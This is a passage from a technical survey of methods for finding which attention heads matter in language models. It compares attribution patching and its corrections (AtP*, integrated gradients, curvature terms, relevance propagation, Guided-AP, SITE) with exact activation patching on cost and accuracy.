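4. Multiply the change in each attention weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

As a formula, with $A_k$ for the attention weight on position $k$:

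$$\hat I_{\text{query}}=\sum_k\big(A_k^{\text{patched}}-A_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}$$

If patching would raise an attention weight from 0.018 to 0.881, and the metric rises by 3 per unit of attention, the ordinary estimate is 3 × 0.106 = 0.32. The corrected estimate is 3 × 0.863 = 2.59.

Keys take more work because each key affects the attention weights at its own position and every later one. Recomputing the softmax separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first rises to 0.75, the other two share the remaining 0.25 in the ratio 3 to 2, becoming 0.15 and 0.10. Calculating the changed key's new weight therefore gives all the others, so the time grows only with the square of the prompt length.

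Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The fix greatly reduced the number of missed components in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. But it changes only the scores of queries and keys, so it doesn't help with selecting heads by their outputs.

### Effects that cancel

The other reason affects all components, including head outputs. A head can raise the metric directly and lower it through later layers, for example because a backup head becomes less active. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect through one later layer is −4.5, so the total is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

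GradDrop, which Kramár and colleagues designed for this problem, recalculates the estimate once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient passing through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes any effect that runs through the layer. The final score averages the sizes of these estimates:

$$\hat c(\ell,j)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big|\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\,\text{without layer }k}(\ell,j)\big|$$

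The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the head's own layer always gives zero. In the example, dropping the layer that causes the cancellation gives 5, and dropping any other layer gives 0.05. In a 12-layer model, the score is (5 + 10 × 0.05)/11 = 0.5, which happens to equal the true effect. In an 80-layer model, it is 0.11, because one informative estimate is averaged with 78 poor ones. That is still about twice the original score, and it may be enough to move the head into the group worth testing. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the head helps or harms.

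Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the largest improvements in neurons' scores. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, whereas the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect paths.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, or about half as much work if the code reuses intermediate results. For Llama-3.1-70B with frozen weights, the arithmetic for the same 200 pairs of prompts comes to approximately:

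| Method | Forward passes' worth of work per pair | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 42 seconds |
| With the QK fix | up to 5 | up to 70 seconds |
| With GradDrop | 44 | 10 minutes |
| Exact patching at the final token, with reuse | 15 | 3 minutes |
| Exact patching at all positions, full runs | 5,120 | 20 hours |

GradDrop is therefore a poor choice for an ordinary function-vector sweep, because exact patching needs less computation. It makes more sense for scoring many positions separately or for scoring neurons.

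Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*, and they recommend it for a single pair of prompts. Over many pairs, they would drop GradDrop, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts and averaging reduces the problem. They would keep the QK fix, but only for queries and keys, so they would use plain attribution patching for head outputs on a varied set of prompts.

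Effects can also cancel between prompts if a head raises the metric on some and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by taking the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. The resulting score is good for finding heads that affect the metric, but it no longer estimates the average indirect effect, which keeps the signs. Pinier and colleagues kept the signs because they wanted heads that promote the right answer.

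AtP\* also did notably worse at estimating denoising than noising on the indirect-object task, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. The function-vector procedure uses denoising, so their good results for noising may not apply to it.

### Bounding the effects of missed heads

Even the corrected estimates can miss something. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the random-subset method described earlier to limit how large a missed effect could be:

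1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, which the experimenter will patch exactly anyway.
2. Patch random subsets of the remaining components and estimate each one's effect.
3. Choose an effect size $\theta$ and test whether the data rule out an effect at least that large for every remaining component.
4. Find the smallest $\theta$ that the data rule out at the chosen confidence level.

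The test statistic in step 3 is

$$t=\frac{\theta-|\bar i_+-\bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_++s_-^2/n_-}}$$

where $\bar i$, $s$ and $n$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of runs with (+) and without (−) the component. Suppose a head was in 100 of 10,000 runs, the results have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between the two averages is 0.05. The standard error is about 0.10, so at 99% confidence the data rule out an effect of 0.29 or more.

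The least certain head sets the bound for the whole group. If 5,000 heads remained and none had any effect, chance would still give at least one a difference of nearly 0.4, so the overall bound would be about 0.6. That bound is useful if the selected heads have effects of 2 or 3, but not if they have effects of 0.5. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

The bound depends on the same additivity assumption as the subset method. It covers the average effect over the prompts, so a head with opposite effects on different prompts could still go unnoticed.

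### How well the estimates match exact patches

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to connections between components and called this edge attribution patching. To score a connection, they multiply the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. The same two forward passes and one backward pass supply both factors for every connection in the model.

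They compared the scores with exact patches in a four-layer transformer without MLPs, on the task of completing a Python function's documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects ($R^2=0.27$). The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.531, so estimates were typically about twice the true effect. For the connection with the most extreme estimate, they gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric's curve flattened out, much like the sigmoid starting from 0.

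Despite this, edge attribution patching did better than an algorithm based on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, in two of three tasks. Finding a circuit only requires important connections to score higher than unimportant ones, so the sizes of the scores can be quite wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits worked out by hand are an imperfect standard.

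Kramár and colleagues instead used exact patches as the standard in the comparison where gradient estimates beat the group schemes. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not report how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the true ones.

The most relevant comparison for selecting heads in a large model comes from Pinier and colleagues. Llama-3.1-70B had to continue abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, with words in place of the letters. They estimated the effects of all 5,120 heads and also measured each one by exact patching on the same prompts:

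| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between effects | .983 |
| Spearman correlation between ranks | .60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The Pearson correlation (.983) is much higher than the Spearman rank correlation (.60) because a few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while Spearman's gives equal weight to every head's rank. Most heads have almost no effect, so tiny errors can change their order.

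Suppose 5,000 heads have true effects that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.013. The rank correlation between the true and estimated effects of these heads is about .6. If the other 120 heads have effects around 1, the same errors are small relative to those effects, and the Pearson correlation over all 5,120 heads is above .99.

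For selecting heads, the overlaps matter most. The estimates found 19 of the true top 20 and 45 of the top 50, whereas a random list of 20 would contain fewer than one of the top 20 on average. The overlaps don't show whether the missed heads ranked just below the cut-off or far down the list. If they ranked just below it, missing them is probably harmless, since heads near the cut-off tend to have similar effects.

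The ranking of the other heads is much less reliable, so it is not a sound basis for deciding, for example, which heads are least important. This unreliability also weakens any correlation between the estimates and another property measured across all heads. Pinier and colleagues report such correlations with brain similarity, which average only .017 over 17 models. Noise in the ranks probably makes this figure too low, but correcting for a rank agreement of .60 would only raise it to about .03.

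Pinier and colleagues used the estimates for 16 more models without checking them against exact patches, and they caution that a check on one model does not show that the estimates are accurate for the rest. In all 17 models, removing the top-ranked heads did more damage than removing random ones, which suggests that the estimates at least identified important heads.

### Results from models that process images

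Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give a good reason for that caution. They studied two models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured the error in the predicted movement. The same procedure gave very different results for the two models:

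| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | .946 | .972 |
| π0.5 | .089 | .097 |

The estimates for π0.5 were worst when the altered instruction reversed a direction, such as by changing "left" to "right". In four layers, the estimates were near zero or slightly positive, while the effects measured by exact patching were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only to .25.

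Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up as the gradient passes through more layers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates worked well in GR00T's 32-layer action module. These figures come from replacing a whole layer's attention output, which is a larger change than replacing one head's, so they don't directly show how accurate estimates for single heads would be. They do show that good agreement in one model is weak evidence about another with a different architecture.

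Comparing gradients taken on the clean and corrupted runs is a check that takes less compute. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this for heads in vision-language models in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. Their metric was the strength of an internal feature for a spatial relation such as "above", and their corrupted run replaced the image's representation with an average one. They describe the top heads as largely consistent between the two gradients. However, of the three features they show in detail, two had two of their top three heads in common between the gradients, and the third had only one.

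Disagreement between the two gradients is a clear sign that the metric is not linear. The gradients can also agree and both be wrong, so agreement is less informative. For example, if a patch moves the input of a sigmoid from −6 to 6, the slopes at the two ends are identical and both give an estimated effect of 0.03, but the true effect is 0.995.

### Ranking by gradient and patching the leading heads

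The usual compromise, recommended by both Nanda and Kramár et al., is to shortlist heads with attribution patching before using exact patching. The experimenter ranks heads by the absolute value of the estimate, patches the top ones exactly, and makes the final selection using only the exact scores.

Suppose an experimenter wants to find the top 50 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads on 200 prompts. Patching only the 250 heads with the highest estimates takes 50,000 runs instead of 1,024,000, or about one GPU-hour instead of 20. If the true top 50 have estimated ranks up to 80, a list of 250 leaves a comfortable margin. If several of them have estimated ranks between 200 and 250, others probably rank below 250, and the experimenter should patch more heads.

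Syed and colleagues found that a similar combination improved the search for connections. They removed the connections with the lowest estimates and then ran the exact algorithm on the rest. This recovered the circuit for the Python task better than the estimates alone did.

Exact patching of the candidates removes false positives by measuring the true effect of heads with inflated estimates, but it can't recover false negatives, which never became candidates. Checking a few of the remaining heads at random does little to rule these out. If 60 heads sampled from the other 4,870 all lack a large effect, the 95% upper bound on the share that have one is still about 5%, or over 200 heads. The random-subset bound is more informative because each run tests many heads. For patches at the final token, it may be simpler to skip the estimates and run the exact sweep with reuse, which has no false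 negatives of this kind.

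## Correcting the gradient estimate

A shortlist can leave out heads whose estimates are far too low, so several researchers have tried to improve the estimates. One approach averages gradients over the whole change in activation instead of using the gradient at one end. Others add a term for curvature, replace the gradient with a quantity computed by different rules, or learn the typical errors from a few exact patches. Some of these corrections take about as much compute as attribution patching, and some take more than patching every head exactly.

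### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients come from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which used them to attribute a network's prediction to its inputs. The same idea works for a head's output. If $\delta=a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}$ is the change that a patch makes, the effect of the patch is exactly

$$f(a_{\text{clean}})-f(a_{\text{corr}})=\int_0^1\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}+\alpha\delta)\cdot\delta\;d\alpha$$

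The corrected estimate multiplies the change in output by the average gradient along the straight line between the two outputs. In practice, one averages the gradients at a few points on that line. For the sigmoid patch from −4 to 2, three equal segments have midpoints at −3, −1 and 1, where the slopes are 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Their average is 0.1461, and multiplying it by the change of 6 gives an estimate of 0.877. The true effect is 0.863, and the estimate from the gradient at −4 alone was 0.106.

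However, each head has its own path, so with 10 points per path, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. For whole heads, this version of integrated gradients takes 20 to 30 times as much compute as the exact patching it approximates.

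Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this cost by moving all activations together. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. They score connections, but the same formula works for a head's output:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(\ell,j)=\delta_{\ell j}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{a_{\ell j}}M\!\left(e_{\text{corr}}+\tfrac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}}-e_{\text{corr}})\right)$$

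where $e$ stands for the embeddings and $m$ is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$. One set of five forward and backward passes covers every head, so Llama-3.1-70B would need just under three minutes of arithmetic for the 200 pairs of prompts in the earlier examples.

However, using more blends does not make EAP-IG converge to the effect of patching one head, because the other heads change too. Suppose the metric is the product of two heads' outputs, which both rise from 0 to 1. This is the AND arrangement, where patching either head alone into the corrupted run has no effect. As the outputs rise together, the gradient for each head equals the other head's output, which averages ½, so each head scores ½. Each head in an OR pair also scores ½. EAP-IG can therefore find pairs that an exact sweep in one direction misses, but its scores are not estimates of the average indirect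 effect.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They kept the highest-scoring connections, replaced all others with their values from corrupted prompts, and checked how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits from EAP-IG performed at least as well as those from plain edge attribution patching, though circuits from exact patching sometimes performed better than both. Unlike plain attribution patching, EAP-IG works with KL divergence. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the method needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. Function-vector prompts with shuffled answers often don't line up, because the answers can have different numbers of tokens.

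### Adding a term for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient at one end and extend the Taylor expansion by one term:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{HVP}}=\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the head's output. We can compute the vector $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), without computing the whole matrix, by taking the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiating the result. In the sigmoid example, the extra term adds 0.306, which raises the estimate from 0.106 to 0.412, closer to the true effect but still less than half of it.

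For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the formula at the start of each:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_K=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla f\!\left(a_{\text{corr}}+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H\!\left(a_{\text{corr}}+\tfrac{k}{K}\delta\right)\delta\right]$$

If the curvature changes smoothly, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. For the sigmoid, five steps give 0.888 and take ten backward passes. Averaging ten midpoint gradients would give 0.864, so the second derivatives have no advantage in this case.

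The curvature has to describe how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang also tried using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the error rose above 750%. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it.

**Reliability score.** Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate gives

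$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla f\cdot\delta|}$$

A score near zero suggests that the gradient estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The sigmoid patch from −4 to 2 scores 2.9. The patch from −6 to 6 scores 6, although comparing the gradients at its two ends revealed no error. The score can also miss errors. The sigmoid has no curvature at 0, so a patch from 0 to 6 scores zero even though the gradient estimate is three times the true effect.

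Zhang and Wang propose a procedure they call Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Estimate all heads with attribution patching.
2. Flag the heads whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Add the curvature term to the flagged heads only.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. About a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the components above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them. Zhang and Wang put the compute required at 28%, but the numerator of the score is the curvature term, so anyone who has calculated the score can correct the head with no extra compute. Flagging therefore saves little unless the score can be approximated with less compute.

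### Whether the curvature correction is worth its cost

Zhang and Wang give two accounts of the cost. Their main comparison counts two backward passes per head for one step. An appendix describes correcting all heads with two backward passes per prompt, by combining every head's change in one product. For head $i$, that product gives

$$\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which mixes the head's own curvature with its interactions with all the other heads. Patching one head involves only its own curvature, $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i$. The interactions are far from negligible. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the two across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. The interactions, combined as the square root of their summed squares, had a median size 77 times that of a head's own curvature.

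An accurate correction therefore needs a separate product for each head. The running times for the largest models also suggest that Zhang and Wang did it this way. One-step corrections took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for at most 200 prompts per task, whereas two backward passes per prompt would have taken minutes. The table compares the work per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, counting a backward pass as one forward pass:

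| Method | Forward passes' worth of work |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 |
| EAP-IG with 5 blends | 11 |
| Exact patching, full runs | 1,024 |
| Curvature correction, 1 step per head | about 3,000 |
| Curvature correction, 5 steps per head | about 15,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps per head | about 20,000 |

Sharing the first passes between heads would reduce the one-step figure to perhaps 2,000, still twice the figure for exact patching. The gap can be larger in practice. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured 0.13 seconds for one Hessian-vector product, about 15 times the 0.009 seconds for one exact patch, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. For whole heads, patching a head whose estimate looks suspect is therefore simpler than correcting the estimate.

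The accuracy results are still useful because they indicate how much of attribution patching's error comes from curvature. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Years" is the task of completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | 1 step | 5 steps | Integrated gradients |
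|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The paper's headline error reduction of up to 82% comes from the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B. On facts in the same model, five steps reduce the error by only 8%. In Pythia-410M, a single step doubles the error because the change is too large for a second-order expansion.

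The remaining errors are puzzling. Integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases, but in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agree almost perfectly, yet both are about 40% off. The two methods handle curvature differently, so curvature is unlikely to explain an error they share. A mismatch between the reference patches and the estimates, or limited numerical precision, seems more likely.

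The correction improved the selection of heads in several tests. Across 50 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 8 of the true top 10 heads and 19 of the top 20, while the one-step correction found 9 and all 20. One duplicate-token head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. On the years task in the same model, the five-step correction raised the average share of the true top five heads recovered per prompt from 70.1% to 83.2%, while integrated gradients reached 73.0%.

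### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique for explaining a network's output. It runs backward through the network like a gradient calculation, but divides the output among the components of each layer so that the total stays the same. Ordinary gradients don't preserve the total. If a layer multiplies two inputs, 3 and 2, its output is 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for both, a total of 12. The propagation rule halves the gradients, so each input receives 3.

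Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use the resulting coefficient $\rho$ in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{RelP}}(\ell,j)=\rho_{\ell j}\cdot\big(a_{\ell j}(x_{\text{clean}})-a_{\ell j}(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

This is the denoising version, with $\rho$ from the corrupted run. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and implementing it mostly means telling the software to treat certain quantities as constants:

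| Part of the model | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the divisor constant |
| Activation function | Treat it as the input times a factor, and hold the factor constant |
| Gated MLP | Halve the gradient of the product |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |

SiLU, a common activation function, multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. If the input moves from −4 to 2, SiLU's output rises by 1.83. The ordinary gradient at −4 gives an estimate of −0.32, which has the wrong sign. The relevance rule gives 0.11, which has the right sign but misses most of the effect. The rule also has no equivalent of adding more steps, so an experimenter can't use more compute to make the estimate more accurate.

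Holding attention weights constant in the backward pass is a disadvantage for head selection because the gradient estimate then omits any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object task work this way.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their scores with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with their method. The improvements were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching already does better. The results are therefore less impressive for selecting heads than for scoring MLP outputs.

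*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports large differences between the scores from relevance patching and EAP-IG, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 across six tasks and five models. The resulting circuits, made up of heads and whole MLPs, had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method can change the selection more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani did not compare the scores with exact patches, so these figures don't show which method is closer to the true effects. MLPs made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, so someone who wants a list of heads should rank heads separately from MLPs.

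### Selecting function-vector heads by relevance

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) compared relevance propagation with the usual patching procedure on more than 40 tasks, including antonyms, translation, capitalization and picking an item from a list. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and gave each task as a written instruction with no worked examples. For patching, they followed Davidson and colleagues in replacing the instruction with unrelated text of about the same probability.

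Their relevance score is not an estimate of a patch's effect and needs no corrupted prompt. They marked by hand the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They then traced relevance from the right answer $y$ back to each head's attention weights at the final token $S$ and added up the positive values for the marked words:

$$\rho^h=\sum_{j\in J}\max\!\big(\mathcal R(A^h_{S,j}\mid y),\,0\big)$$

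where $J$ is the set of marked words and $A^h_{S,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to word $j$. A head scores highly if its attention to those words contributes to the answer. They used a version of relevance propagation called AttnLRP, which passes half of the relevance through the queries and keys instead of holding attention weights constant.

Both procedures selected 20 heads for use on all tasks. Pham and colleagues then gave the model a question without an instruction and inserted the heads' average outputs, either as one summed vector or separately at each head. Relevance-selected heads gave higher accuracy in all three models with both kinds of insertion, by up to 19.4 percentage points. Inserting the outputs separately also helped, by up to 15.6 points. The time savings were much larger, as these speeds on one Nvidia RTX 5090 show:

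| Model | Prompts per minute, patching | Prompts per minute, relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.57 | 1,542 | 337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.63 | 1,308 | 803 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.96 | 1,168 | 394 |

With 25 prompts per task, patching Llama-3.1-8B would take about 11 hours, and relevance propagation less than a minute. An exact sweep that reuses stored keys and values would narrow this gap, since only the final token is patched. For a 20-token prompt, it would need the arithmetic of about 27 forward passes, which is roughly ten times that of relevance propagation instead of hundreds of times.

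Relevance propagation's accuracy advantage depends on using one set of heads for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, patching and relevance gave comparable accuracy. With a shared set, only relevance-selected heads could meaningfully reproduce the capitalization and translation tasks. This may be because the patching procedure averages gains in probability, which gives these tasks little weight if the right answer starts out very unlikely. If so, a different metric or average might improve the patching procedure as much as relevance propagation does.

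The two procedures mostly chose different heads, and the ones they shared were in the middle layers. High accuracy therefore shows that relevance-selected heads are useful for steering, but not that they would rank highly in an exact sweep. Marking the task words by hand also limits the method to prompts where a few words define the task.

### Learning the errors from exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, Guided-AP, uses exact patches to correct the estimates for components it did not patch. If a head has been patched exactly, Guided-AP uses its measured effect. For any other head $i$, it uses $g_i+c_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient estimate and $c_i$ is a correction learned from earlier errors. Their experiments on heads rely on errors recurring across prompts. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect by 0.2 on several prompts, adding 0.2 should improve the estimates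 for that head on new prompts.

They tested this on all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and all 784 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact patches spread over 50 prompts, choosing heads with large estimates. They averaged each measured head's errors and added the result to its average estimate over 100 new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts. The table gives the change in the error of the average effects, compared with plain attribution patching:

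| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Indirect object | +5% | +52% |

Zhang and colleagues do not consider the subject–verb improvements established. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction clearly made the estimates worse. They suggest that this happened because they measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large. For example, suppose a head's estimate is accurate on nine prompts but 0.5 too high on the tenth. The average error is 0.05. If the only exact patch is on the tenth prompt, the correction subtracts 0.5 from the average estimate and leaves an error of 0.45. Measuring heads on random prompts would avoid this bias, but would take more patches to cover the important heads.

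They also tried using past errors to choose which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt, instead of patching those with the largest estimates. Information about past errors came from exact patches and curvature calculations. With only 16 heads patched per prompt, the learned choice made up for its initial computation after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts in the cases where it helped. In projections for 1,000 prompts, patching the largest estimates did significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and the learned choice did so in none.

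Most people who select heads use a few hundred prompts, and an exact sweep is probably a better use of their time. For factual completion in Qwen3-8B, the 1,600 patches took 14 seconds on an H100. At that speed, patching all 1,152 heads on all 50 prompts would take a little over eight minutes and leave no approximation error to correct.

#### Results for neurons

Guided-AP makes more sense for neurons, because a single layer can contain over 14,000. Its version for neurons uses no earlier prompts. It patches 64 neurons, chosen to cover the whole range of estimates, and shifts the estimates for all other neurons by the median error. It then patches the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B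 and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

The same experiments included curvature corrections for 256 neurons per layer. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, a four-step correction took 132 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.3%. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds.

### Lower error without a better ranking

An average error weights every head equally, but selection depends on the order of the few highest scores. Suppose a correction halves an error of 0.01 on 1,142 unimportant heads, but lowers the estimate for the true tenth-best head from 0.50 to 0.40. The summed error falls by 5.6, but if the eleventh head has an estimate of 0.45, it now takes tenth place and the selection is worse.

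Zhang and colleagues found a similar result on the indirect-object task in Qwen3-8B. Using curvature calculations to choose which heads to patch reduced the average error by 11%, but the share of the true top ten heads recovered fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. Correcting the average effects did not clearly improve top-ten recovery on any task, including factual completion, where the error fell by more than three quarters.

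Zhang and Wang's one-step correction also made some rankings worse. They scored the top five heads on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. In Pythia-410M, the correction lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.70 on the indirect-object task and from 1.00 to 0.87 on the years task. On individual prompts in the years task, however, it increased the average overlap with the true top five from 76.0% to 80.4%. Someone who selects heads by their average effect should test a correction on the ranking of those averages, because better rankings on individual prompts don't guarantee a better final list.

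## Choosing heads without patching each one

The corrections in the previous section are all meant to approximate the value an exact patch would give, but several other methods choose heads without estimating that value. One method trains a mask with a weight for every head, adjusting the weights together to find a set of heads that jointly lets the model perform a task. Another uses ordinary forward passes to score heads by how well their attention or output reflects the task, whether or not the model uses them for its answer. Both can take much less compute than a sweep, but a head that ranks high by either method may have no indirect effect of its own.

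### Learning where to insert the averages

SITE, the learned selection that Park and colleagues timed against function vectors, begins like the function-vector procedure. It averages each head's final-token output over 50 prompts with ten worked examples each. It then runs the model on questions without examples and mixes each head's own output $a_{\ell j}$ with its average $\bar a_{\ell j}$:

$$a'_{\ell j}=(1-\alpha_{\ell j})\,a_{\ell j}+\alpha_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

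A weight $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the head alone, and a weight of 1 is a complete patch. All weights start at 0.5. Over 400 steps, gradient descent changes them to make the right answers more likely, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_{\ell j}}=\nabla_{a'_{\ell j}}\mathcal L\cdot(\bar a_{\ell j}-a_{\ell j})$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss. This is the attribution-patching formula with the loss as its metric, except that all the other heads have mixed outputs at the same time.

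If each step uses one question, as in Park and colleagues' pseudocode, training and validation take about as much computation as 2,000 forward passes, mostly on short prompts. Patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B on 25 longer prompts takes 25,600 forward passes.

Multimodal Task Vectors, a 2024 method, had already learned which heads to select, but it made a yes-or-no choice for each. Such choices have no gradient, so it used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a set of heads, inserts their average activations, and makes heads from successful sets more likely to appear in later samples. Learning this way is noisy because each trial gives one result for the whole set and doesn't show which heads contributed to it.

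Park and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table also includes LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, which trained 3.4 million parameters here, compared with 1,024 for SITE. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. The last two columns show results on collections of harder knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Method | 57 function-vector tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench Hard |
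|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.9% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 76.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Function vectors | 33.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 73.2% | 34.7% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| SITE | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| LoRA | 86.8% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 60.4% |

Across 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, SITE beat ten-example prompts by an average of 10 to 14 percentage points on the function-vector tasks. The 50 prompts used for SITE's averages are mostly unnecessary, since a single prompt gave 89.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

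SITE's 57-point lead over function vectors comes partly from differences other than the choice of heads. SITE trains on labelled questions from each task and inserts each average at its own head, whereas a function vector is one sum added at one layer. The function-vector settings were borrowed from Llama-2-7B and may also have suited the newer model badly, since a simpler method that replaces the whole residual stream at one layer scored 59.1%. The comparison with ten-example prompts is a better guide to SITE's practical value.

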